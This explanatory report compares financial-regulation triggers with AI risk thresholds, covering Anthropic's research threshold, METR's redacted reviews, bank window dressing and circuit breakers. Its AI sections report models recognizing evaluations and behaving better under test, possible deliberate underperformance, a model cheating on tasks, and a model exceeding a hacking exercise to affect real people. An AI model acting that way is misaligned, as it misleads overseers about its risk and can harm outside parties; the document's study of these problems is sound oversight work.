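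Forecasts are also harder to check. An outside evaluator can recompute a trend from past scores, as METR did, but nobody can yet compare Anthropic's forecast with the results. Even when results are available, outsiders will have no published prediction to compare them with, because Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

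The company's incentives do not settle whether to believe its forecast. A developer would normally prefer not to announce that it has crossed a danger threshold, which makes the announcement more credible. But omitting a known risk from a share offering could bring lawsuits, and some investors may welcome news that a company is improving its products twice as fast. The best outside support for the forecast is that METR, which has no shares to sell, had just reached a similar estimate of the current pace.

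### The redacted evidence

Readers can recalculate the credit-to-GDP gap, but not Anthropic's pace of progress, for which they have only METR's conclusions and one index. METR states that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. The redacted material includes forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence on which Anthropic based its determination five days later.

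Anthropic said it removed confidential details that could help other AI developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, because a detailed account of how Anthropic automates its research would help competitors do the same, spreading the danger that the threshold is meant to detect. But the redactions also protect trade secrets, and outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic withheld for safety and how much for commercial advantage.

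METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than leaving evidence out silently, because readers know which conclusions they are taking on trust. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to put it together.

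In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a different part of the August report for METR. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, but made no redactions. However, these reviewers had seen only the internal risk report, so they had less confidential information to reveal. The METR team with the best access that autumn could publish the smallest part of what it had learned.

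Mowshowitz regretted how much was redacted but thought the investigation justified the redactions, and he urged Congress to obtain the full report. Legislators could then check the evidence without giving it to competitors, much as bank examiners read loan files that the public never sees.

### Capabilities that outgrow the tests

On November 20, METR published new evidence on how quickly the indicators become outdated. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the time horizons of public models. A time horizon is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. On METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They had been about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of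 tasks.

At that rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. Tests that remain useful until time horizons reach 100 hours would last less than seven months. Time horizons would more than triple in the six months that can pass between Anthropic's risk reports.

Models had also become harder to measure. They usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimization, so comparing them with those people no longer shows how much better a new model is than the last one. Longer tasks would help, but someone has to spend days on each to establish how long it takes. The 27-hour figure also comes from tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score too, but a single number for such work is much less reliable. Choosing a promising research question is one such task, and it matters a great deal to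 whether AI can take over research.

This is a reason to measure the pace of progress, as Anthropic's threshold does, instead of relying on a fixed exam. But an index of progress is itself built from benchmark scores. As models reach the top of the old benchmarks, the index depends more on new ones, and it becomes harder to know whether a given rise in the index means the same as it did two years earlier.

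### What Anthropic had to do next

Crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. As with the biological thresholds, the strictest measures are only recommendations for the whole industry:

| | What Anthropic plans to do itself | What it recommends for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Theft and misuse | Carry out ambitious "moonshot" research on security | Make a strong case that even teams backed by leading states could not do significantly more catastrophic harm by using or stealing a model |
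| Insiders | Keep central logs of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for threats from staff and from AI systems | Make sure that no insider, including the chief executive, can use the models to cause catastrophe |
| The models' own goals | Assess its models' behavior systematically, and test the methods of assessment | Show that the models have no dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause catastrophe on their own |
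| Testing safeguards | Become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its established bug bounty programs together | Meet a standard at which even well-funded attackers could not reliably get around the safeguards |

Anthropic's own plans are mostly for research, monitoring and testing. These would be useful, but several would take a long time, so a developer would need to start them well before reaching the threshold. Anthropic suggests that it might make sense to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and trigger milder versions of the same steps.

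Anthropic's firmest new duty is to give at least one external reviewer a nearly unredacted version of any risk report that covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, must approve the choice. Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether the redactions were justified. The reviewer is still not allowed to reveal confidential information, so a future review could have the same gaps as METR's.

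It is unclear when this duty begins. The policy defines a model as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that the model crosses the research threshold. Anthropic's November conclusion was about its future models and its rate of progress, and Anthropic did not name a current model that had crossed the threshold. The same definition applies to its two promises to delay development. A company could therefore acknowledge that it had met the threshold and still maintain that these commitments applied to none of its models. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has argued this, but the wording allows it.

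In the November 10 filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the data and their implications, and that more reports would follow. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Under the policy's schedule, the next full risk report is due by mid-February 2027.

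## How the measured number is changed without changing the risk

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an adviser to the Bank of England, warned that a statistical relationship tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. His warning, now known as Goodhart's law, was about the money supply, but economists apply it to all kinds of indicators. A trigger rule gives a firm a reason to stay on the right side of a threshold, and changing the reported number may be much cheaper than reducing the risk.

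Suppose a firm can get back under a threshold by lowering its risk at cost c, or by lowering only the number at cost k. If it cares only about money, it will game the rule by lowering only the number whenever k is below c. If regulators catch gaming with probability p and impose a fine F, the expected cost of gaming rises to k + pF. With c at $50 million, k at $5 million and F at $200 million, gaming is cheaper as long as the chance of getting caught is below 22.5 percent. Much of what banks do to their numbers is legal, so it carries no fine and costs them only k.

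Where the number comes from largely determines how small k is:

| Source of the number | Cheap way to change it |
|---|---|
| A snapshot on a known date | Shrink for a few days |
| The firm's own risk estimate | Estimate low |
| A rule that depends on who bears the loss | Pay someone else to bear it |
| A test the firm runs on its own product | Test less thoroughly |
| An input, such as training compute | Get the same result with less of that input |

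Regulators usually try to raise k. They can also lower c, for instance by funding research into cheaper safeguards. Lowering c weakens the motive for gaming and needs no policing.

### Shrinking for the reporting date

The Basel Committee requires the world's most systemically important banks to hold extra capital. It gives each large bank a score based on its share of activities such as cross-border lending and derivatives. A score from 130 to 229 adds 1 percent of risk-weighted assets to a bank's requirement, and a score from 230 to 329 adds 1.5 percent. Most of the data describe a single day, the end of the financial year. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and a usual score of 235 can therefore avoid raising $5 billion of capital if it lowers its score by six points by December 31.

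Markus Behn and three other economists found in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (2022) that systemically important banks cut back a range of activities at year-end, which lowered their requirements. The cuts were larger at banks that had more to gain and at banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust. The ranking of banks may therefore partly reflect how quickly each can cut back at year-end.

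Activity also falls at year-end for other reasons, so comparing countries gives better evidence. In a repurchase agreement (repo), a bank lends cash overnight or for a few days and holds securities as collateral. Repos are safe and earn very little, but the leverage ratio counts them in full. European regulators long calculated that ratio from the last day of the quarter, while American regulators used an average over the quarter.

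In a 2015 working paper for the Office of Financial Research, part of the US Treasury, Benjamin Munyan found that dealers owned by foreign banks withdrew an average of $170 billion from the American repo market at the end of each quarter. This was about a tenth of the market and more than twice the fall during the turmoil of 2008. The withdrawals came mainly from dealers whose home regulators looked at a single day's figures.

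The cost of lowering a reported number depends on the reporting method. In an invented example, a bank has $50 billion of repos that earn $50 million a year. Giving up the business would cost it the whole $50 million (c). If the bank reports on only four days a year, leaving the market on those days would cost about $550,000 (k). Under daily averaging, leaving for those four days would lower its reported repos by only about 1 percent. To remove all $50 billion from the average, the bank would have to stay out all year, so k would equal c.

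Window dressing also does some harm of its own, because borrowers who rely on repos have to find other lenders four times a year.

### Risk weights that banks calculate themselves

Since the 2000s, many large banks have used their own models to estimate how likely each borrower is to default. Lower estimates reduce the risk weights, which raises a bank's capital ratio even if its loans and capital stay the same.

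It is hard to prove that a bank's estimate of default risk is too low, because a risky loan often gets repaid. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2018), Matthew Plosser and João Santos of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York addressed this by comparing estimates from banks that shared a loan to the same company, as banks often do. The company's chance of default is the same whichever bank estimates it, so any difference between estimates comes from the banks.

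Banks with less capital estimated lower default rates, and a single bank's estimates also fell when its capital fell. Honest mistakes should not follow this pattern. Across a portfolio, the gap in estimated default rates was as large as 1 percentage point, which could raise a bank's Tier 1 capital ratio by as much as a third, for example from 9 percent to 12 percent, without any new capital.

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Behn, Haselmann and Vig found in German loan data that banks systematically underreported risk after regulators let them use their own risk models, and that those with the most to gain underreported it the most. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier than their models estimated.

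Gaming of this kind can even increase the risk. *Banks and capital requirements* (Aldasoro, Barth and colleagues, 2026), a survey of earlier research, reports that when European regulators demanded more capital in 2011, banks that fell short cut their lending overall but moved credit toward distressed firms whose losses they had underreported. They presumably did this because a default would have exposed the losses. In Denmark, by contrast, new capital rules raised banks' capital ratios and also made their assets less risky, according to the same survey.

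### Insuring loans when the buffer rises

The Aldasoro paper is mainly about how banks respond to the countercyclical buffer. The buyer of a credit default swap pays a regular fee, and the seller covers the loss if a borrower defaults. If a bank insures a loan this way, regulators may let it replace the borrower's risk weight with the seller's, which is often lower.

The researchers matched European records of these swaps with loans that groups of banks had made to companies. The data cover 388 banks and 1,015 borrowers from November 2017 to April 2024. For each bank and borrower, they calculated the uninsured share of the loan, which would be 70 percent for a €10 million loan with €3 million of insurance.

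The buffer rate depends on where the borrower is, so the researchers could compare how the same bank, in the same month, insured loans to similar firms in countries with different rates. Raising the buffer rate by 1 percentage point reduced the uninsured share by about 53 percentage points. The response was strongest at banks that already lent heavily in the country concerned.

For example, a bank with a €100 million loan weighted at 100 percent needs €7 million of capital when the total requirement is 7 percent, and €8 million if the buffer raises the requirement to 8 percent. If the bank then insures €53 million of the loan with a seller weighted at 20 percent, the risk-weighted amount falls to €57.6 million (47 + 10.6). The bank now needs only €4.6 million of capital, which is less than it needed before the buffer went up.

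Whether this is evasion depends on what the buffer is for. If it is meant to protect the bank that made the loan, the swap serves that purpose, because the bank has paid the seller to bear more than half of any loss. Aldasoro and colleagues also note that banks that can buy these swaps may not need to cut lending as much.

But the buffer is meant to protect the whole financial system, and the loss has only moved to another firm. If the seller is well capitalized and its other business would survive a downturn in that country, the system is probably safer. If the seller is exposed to the same downturn, it may fail to pay just when many borrowers default. The American insurer AIG sold this kind of protection on mortgage securities before 2008 and needed a government rescue. Regulators would have to know who sold the swaps, and how much capital stood behind them, to tell whether the risk had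 really been transferred.

The timing suggests that banks bought the insurance because of the rule. They responded much more when a higher buffer rate took effect than when the country announced it. A bank worried only about the country's economy would have no reason to wait for the rate to take effect.

The size of the effect is harder to explain, because the higher buffer adds only a small incentive for such a large change in behavior. In the example, the swap would have saved the bank about €3 million of capital before the buffer went up, and it saves €3.4 million afterwards. Perhaps insurance was already almost worth the fees, but the estimate needs confirmation from other data. It also covers only firms large enough for traders to write swaps on their debt. A bank cannot insure its loans to small businesses this way, so the 53 points greatly overstate how much force the buffer as a whole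 loses.

### Testing an AI model less thoroughly

A bank has to pay something to shrink its balance sheet or insure a loan. An AI developer can get a lower score on a test of dangerous abilities by testing less, which saves money, so k, the cost of lowering the measured number, is negative. The developer may not intend this result, and the test records look much the same whether a team stopped early because it was busy or because it preferred not to find anything.

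A model's score can depend heavily on how much effort testers put in. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60 percent of the time. If testers run it 101 times and take the majority answer, they will be right about 98 percent of the time, provided the errors are independent. Models often repeat the same error across attempts, so the gain is usually smaller, but two honest testers can still report very different scores for the same model.

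In a report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its users or developer, Anthropic found that the model often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) argued that the model could plausibly do hour-long software tasks reliably if someone spent far more on running it, for instance by combining 1,000 attempts. METR did not think this changed the report's conclusion, because the method was impractical and an hour was still far below the dangerous level. For a model closer to a threshold, the same difference in spending could determine whether it is measured as above or below it.

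A developer can also run many tests and report only the convenient results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on a popular public ranking before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and chance moved each score by about 10 points, the highest score would be roughly 20 points too high. Meta wanted a high score, but a developer near a danger threshold could use the same method equally well to get a low one.

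Timing also matters, because companies often assess a model when they release it to the public, although their own staff may have used it for months by then. A bank's year-end report similarly leaves out most of the year. METR tried an alternative between February 16 and March 16, 2026, examining the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers whatever the companies were using in that window, released or not. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) said that for risks from misaligned models, such periodic company-wide reviews were much more promising than reviews of one model at its release.

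### Models that recognize a test

Unlike a loan book under examination, an AI model may be able to detect that it is being tested, and may behave differently as a result.

In 2015, American regulators announced that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote this software deliberately, so the case still fits the model of a firm that compares k with c. But training can lead an AI model to behave differently in tests than in ordinary use without anyone having chosen that, and fines on the developer would not necessarily prevent it.

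In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for human judges. A model that recognizes a test does not necessarily act on that knowledge, but by mid-2025 models could already recognize tests much better than by guessing. AI models have improved a great deal since then.

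A trigger based on test results may fail to fire if a model recognizes the tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share t of real situations. If it recognizes a share r of tests, always behaves well in those, and treats the rest as real, testers will measure a misbehavior rate of t × (1 − r). Now suppose one model recognizes no tests and misbehaves in 10 percent of them, while its successor misbehaves in 2 percent. The successor may be five times safer, or it may be just as dangerous and recognize 80 percent of the tests. Testers cannot tell which from the scores alone.

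The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but in October 2026 Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness that they were being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

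The institute has since stopped enabling internet access by default. That is a sensible precaution after such an incident, but a test without internet access looks less like real use, so models may recognize it more easily as a test.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened the results of the alignment assessment. By August, Anthropic had added this to its own list of limitations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that such awareness may be more common, and its models' hidden capabilities stronger, than the company believes.

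A model might also score low on purpose. Anthropic argued in 2025 that this would rarely help a model with bad aims, because a model that seems unreliable gets less work and fewer opportunities to do harm. METR disagreed, arguing that a model might have reasons to hide its abilities until later. Both arguments are about motives, which nobody can observe directly, so evidence from other sources is more useful.

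METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes such evidence for OpenAI's GPT-5. METR used AI to read the model's written reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. The search also found many cases of the model cheating on tasks. METR gave OpenAI a checklist of questions about whether anything would make the results misleading, and OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence. METR warned that the approach would need considerable work as models became more capable.

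### Staying under a compute threshold

Legal thresholds based on training compute look harder to game, since a developer cannot easily understate how much computing thousands of chips have done. But training compute is an input to a model's ability, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less compute.

One way is distillation, which means training a smaller model on the answers of a stronger one. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into a model with about 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The distilled model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a hard school mathematics contest, compared with 47 percent when DeepSeek trained the same starting model directly with reinforcement learning.

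DeepSeek's extra training added very little compute. Training compute is roughly 6 times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the short pieces of text a model learns from. The starting model, from the Qwen family, had learned from 18 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, or about a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek then trained it on 800,000 sample answers. Even at 10,000 tokens each and two passes through the data, this added less than a tenth of 1 percent to the total.

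Developers have also moved effort from initial training to later stages. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, despite being more capable, because OpenAI had put more of its effort into reinforcement learning. A customer can also use more compute to run a model after the developer has finished counting, as with the 101 attempts.

Legislators anticipated some ways of keeping measured compute low. California's SB 53 counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, and the EU's AI Act also counts compute used to produce synthetic training data. On a plain reading, neither law counts the compute used to train a stronger model that served as a teacher. They also do not count the compute customers use to run the finished model.

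Companies do some of this for commercial reasons, not to avoid regulation. Distilled models are cheaper to run, so companies would make them even if no law mentioned compute. Goodhart's law usually describes a number that people distort under pressure, but compute would stop indicating risk even if no developer tried to stay below the threshold. Penalties won't prevent this, which is one more reason to use compute only as a first filter.

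### What has made gaming harder

Averaging has the clearest record in banking, as the repo market shows. In 2019, the Basel Committee told banks to disclose leverage ratios based on daily averages of their repos alongside the quarter-end figure. In March 2024, it proposed using averages for most of the data that determine banks' systemic-importance scores.

Averaging test results would be a mistake for AI capabilities, because the danger depends on the most a model can do. If a model fails nine attempts at a dangerous task and succeeds at the tenth, the average obscures the fact that it can do the task. A developer should test throughout development and use the highest result. This keeps the main advantage of averaging, which is that the outcome doesn't depend on a single date.

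Using several indicators also raises k, because a firm has to change all of them. The leverage ratio backs up the risk weights in this way, but it treats all assets alike, so a bank constrained by it has a reason to swap safe assets for risky ones. For AI models, a good second indicator would be one that a model cannot easily recognize as a test, such as a sample of its ordinary work. Developers can collect such a sample only after people have started using the model.

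The strongest evidence on inspectors comes from a field experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and three colleagues described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories there chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers randomly chose a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements without warning. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

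The trial changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of surprise checks. But it shows that gaming fell when firms no longer chose their own inspectors, as AI developers still do.

### How far outside testers can see

METR's role with Anthropic is the closest thing in AI to a resident bank examiner's. In 2025, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted sabotage report, an internal critique of it and answers from key employees. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of the issues. METR found the redactions in the public version justified and agreed that the risk was low.

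A year later, METR was much less comfortable. In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's report, which claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk.

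The argument therefore depends heavily on how capability is measured. If the models are stronger than the tests indicate, the main reason for calling the risk low disappears. Capabilities were also rising quickly, so the argument would soon weaken even if every test was accurate.

The review also benefited from access to the internal report, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Still, Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They had only the internal report to go on, so they could criticize its reasoning and evidence but had no independent way to discover something its writers had missed.

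Anthropic has since widened METR's access. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators and compared them with the supervisors who work inside banks. On October 15 the company announced that six METR staff were getting almost the same access to tools and systems as its own risk team, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic also gave up any veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis, although it could still redact confidential evidence, as it did in November.

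*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison with banking. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has.

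The October review sharply criticized Anthropic while the company still had the right to block publication, which is fairly good evidence against the suspicion that METR would go easy on Anthropic. The objection that METR lacks authority is much harder to answer. A bank examiner can demand records and return without the bank's permission, whereas METR can look only for as long as Anthropic lets it and cannot make the company fix what it finds.

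## When people rush to act before a trigger is reached

A firm that games a trigger keeps the number on the right side of the threshold, but investors and traders can push it across. If they know that a crossing will hurt whoever is still exposed, each has a reason to get out early, and when many do, the crossing comes sooner.

Suppose 100 people each put $1 million into a fund. The fund keeps $40 million in liquid assets, meaning cash and securities it can turn into cash within a week, and lends out the rest for longer. If liquid assets fall below 30 percent of the total, the fund may charge a 2 percent fee, or $20,000, to anyone who leaves. Moving to a safer fund today costs an investor about $200 in lost interest. For someone who will need the money soon, leaving now is worthwhile once the chance of having to pay the fee exceeds 1 percent.

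The fund pays withdrawals from its liquid assets. After 14 withdrawals it has $86 million in total, of which $26 million, or 30.2 percent, is liquid, and the fifteenth takes it below the 30 percent line. If eight investors leave because they have bills to pay, only seven more have to leave to take the fund below the line. The remaining investors can work this out and know that everyone else can too, so they have a reason to leave early even if nobody doubts the fund's loans. Without the rule, the fund could have repaid 40 investors before it had to sell anything.

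### Money market funds in March 2020

Money market funds take in cash, invest it in short-term debt and let investors withdraw on any day. Prime funds lend mainly to banks and companies. In 2008, investors rushed to withdraw from prime funds after one fund lost money on Lehman Brothers' debt. In 2014, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule much like the one in the example. From October 2016, a prime fund whose weekly liquid assets fell below 30 percent could charge a withdrawal fee of up to 2 percent or stop withdrawals for up to 10 business days (a "gate"). Funds also had to publish their liquidity every day.

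The SEC intended fees and gates to give panicking investors time to cool off. Kara Stein, one of its five commissioners, warned that investors would rush to withdraw their money as a gate became more likely. The rule passed by three votes to two.

Between March 9 and March 20, 2020, as Covid-19 spread, investors withdrew $96 billion from prime funds for institutions, about 30 percent of the total. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, tested whether the 30 percent liquidity line had made the run worse. These Federal Reserve economists compared each fund's daily withdrawals with the latest liquidity figure investors could see, which was two days old, and adjusted for differences in yield, size, risky holdings and other fund features.

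In the month before the run, liquidity made no clear difference to withdrawals. During the run, a fund with 6.5 percentage points less in weekly liquid assets lost an extra 0.9 percent of its assets per day, about a third of the average daily outflow. Among funds below 40 percent liquidity, the same difference was associated with an extra outflow of 2 percent of assets per day. That was a third more than at funds above 50 percent, so investors became more sensitive to liquidity as funds got closer to the trigger.

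Three of the researchers' tests suggest that investors were reacting to the rule, and not simply leaving funds that were short of cash. First, funds also published their daily liquid assets, which turn into cash within a day. This figure should matter even more to a worried investor, but no fee or gate depended on it, and it did not predict withdrawals. Second, in the 2008 run, before the rule, the estimated effect of weekly liquidity was about a seventh as large and did not grow near 30 percent. Third, some funds happened to hold more debt that matured during the run, which brought in cash whatever their investors did. Differences in liquidity from this source still predicted withdrawals.

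The 2008 comparison is the weakest of the three because funds did not have to publish the figure then, so the researchers had to approximate it. The result for daily liquid assets is more convincing. Publishing a number was evidently not enough to make investors run, although Li and colleagues think publication may have made the threshold more dangerous.

Only one fund fell below 30 percent, and no fund imposed a fee or a gate, but the possibility was enough to make investors withdraw. The SEC's *Money Market Fund Reforms* (2023) describes how managers also had an incentive to stay above the line by selling longer-term debt into a nearly frozen market instead of using their liquid assets. The fund in the example has $40 million of liquid assets, but a manager determined to stay above 30 percent can pay out only about $14 million of that. The run stopped after the Federal Reserve began lending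 against the funds' assets on March 23.

The SEC concluded that the rule appeared to have increased the risk of runs without providing the intended benefits. It was cautious about the size of the effect because investors also feared the pandemic and needed cash, and some funds with plenty of liquidity had large withdrawals too. In 2023 it abolished temporary gates, removed the link between liquidity and fees, and raised the minimum for weekly liquid assets from 30 to 50 percent.

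Institutional prime funds must now charge a fee when withdrawals exceed new deposits by more than 5 percent of assets in a single day, unless the cost of meeting them is negligible. Investors can't predict this trigger as easily as the old one. A fund with 32 percent liquidity today may well have less tomorrow, so investors could tell when it was nearing the old threshold, but tomorrow's withdrawals depend on many separate decisions. The fee is also supposed to match what the withdrawals cost the fund. If the estimate is right, investors who stay don't bear that cost, so they have much less reason to leave first.

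### Circuit breakers in China and the United States

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which halt trading when an index falls by a set percentage. A trader who has to sell today may hurry if a halt looks likely, and the extra selling brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on January 1, 2016, after a crash the previous summer. If the CSI 300 share index rose or fell 5 percent from its previous close, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and at 7 percent it stopped for the day. On January 4, the first trading day, the index was down 5 percent at 1:12 p.m. and 7 percent at 1:33. On January 7 it fell by the same amounts by 9:42 and 9:58 a.m., so the market closed less than half an hour after it opened. Regulators suspended the breaker from the next day.

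The United States had a similar experience in 1997, and the difference from 2020 is striking:

| | First halt | Next threshold | After trading resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, October 1997 | 350 points (4.5%), for 30 minutes | 550 points (about 7%), closing the market for the day | Reached in 24 minutes |
| China, January 2016 | 5%, for 15 minutes | 7%, closing the market for the day | Reached in about 6 minutes on January 4 and 1 minute on January 7 |
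| US, March 2020 | 7%, for 15 minutes | 13%, for another 15 minutes | Not reached on any of the four days with a halt |

In the first two cases, traders returning from a halt knew that a further fall of 2 or 3 percentage points would stop trading until the next day. In 2020 the next halt was 6 points away, and it would have been only another short pause. A 20 percent fall would have closed the American market for the day.

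Three episodes don't prove that the spacing caused the rush, and researchers disagree about how strong the effect is. In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues examined Chinese index futures minute by minute. As the index neared the 5 percent line, sudden price jumps became more likely, and demand for immediate trades rose while the supply of offers stayed about the same. Prices did not become more likely to fall, and ordinary volatility did not rise. In an earlier period without the breaker, the distance to 5 percent made no significant difference to the chance of a jump.

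This is evidence of a pull, but it comes from only 10 jumps over four days. Jian and colleagues also left out all data after each day's first halt, so their results do not cover the rush from 5 to 7 percent. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, studied the two days with halts and concluded that the breaker delayed price adjustment and added to volatility.

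On the other hand, minute-by-minute prices for 2015 show no tendency for the index to keep moving to 7 percent once it had moved 5 percent. But China had no circuit breaker in 2015, so traders had no halt to avoid. The prices are better evidence that the thresholds were too low, because the index spent about 3 percent of its trading time that year at least 5 percent away from the previous close. Traders also had other reasons to sell in January 2016, since Chinese shares kept falling later that month without the breaker.

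*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains the pull toward a threshold with a model in which investors differ in how many shares they want to hold. A halt leaves investors unable to sell their shares while news keeps arriving. That makes fewer people want to own shares, so the price has to fall further before the halt to attract buyers. According to Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, the researchers found that volatility and trading in American index futures from 2013 to 2020 rose as the market neared a threshold, as the model predicted, and that volatility rose faster the closer the market got. But volatility tends to rise on any day of heavy losses, so this pattern alone is not conclusive.

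The exchanges reached a different conclusion about March 2020. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) found no magnet effect at the 7 or 13 percent thresholds. On the worst day, the index fell as far as 12.2 percent after the halt but never reached 13, and on March 11 it fell 6.1 percent without reaching 7. The World Federation of Exchanges, in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, reports that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. Exchanges run these breakers, so both groups were judging their own members' work.

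Their evidence is fairly good on the 13 percent threshold and weaker on the 7 percent one. On March 16 the index crossed the 7 percent threshold one second after the market opened, leaving no time for a rush during regular trading. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that prices in that month's episodes seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold. Most of these findings would fit a modest pull towards 7 percent and nothing comparable at 13 percent.

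Chen recommends setting thresholds further from normal price movements in volatile markets, and looking for direct signs that trading has broken down instead of relying on the price alone.

### When the indicator is a market price

Share prices move long before capital ratios do, which tempts regulators to use them as indicators. But a share price also reflects what investors expect the regulator to do.

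*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (2010), by Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Simpson Prescott, shows how trading in anticipation of a regulator's action can destroy the information the regulator wants. Suppose regulators replace the managers of any bank whose shares would otherwise be worth less than $50, and new managers add $6 to the value of a share. A bank worth $47 a share under its old managers trades at $53 if investors expect the regulators to step in. A healthy bank worth $53 a share also trades at $53, so regulators who see only the price cannot tell which bank needs help. If they leave both alone, investors stop expecting help and the weak bank's shares fall to $47, which gives the regulators reason to step in after all.

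An examiner who can estimate the bank's value to within $2 can tell the two apart. Market prices can therefore add to what examiners know but cannot replace examiners.

Suresh Sundaresan and Zhenyu Wang described a related problem in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger* (2015). They studied bonds that convert into shares when a bank's share price falls to a set level, so that the bank has less debt when it is weak. Suppose a bank has $100 million left after its other debts, 10 million shares, and one such bond worth $10 million. The bond converts into 5 million new shares if the share price falls to $8.

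If investors expect no conversion, each share is worth $9 (90 divided by 10), and the bond does not convert. If they expect conversion, each share is worth $6.67 (100 divided by 15), and the bond converts. The bank is the same in both cases, and a rumor could move the share price from one to the other. Bondholders would gain $23 million from the conversion, so they have a reason to start the rumor or bet against the shares.

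Terms that favor the shareholders cause the opposite problem, where no share price is consistent with the rule. Say the bond converts into only half a million shares and the bank's $100 million has shrunk to $88 million. Without conversion, a share is worth $7.80, which is below the trigger, so the bond should convert. But conversion would raise the share's value to $8.38, which is above the trigger, so the bond should not convert.

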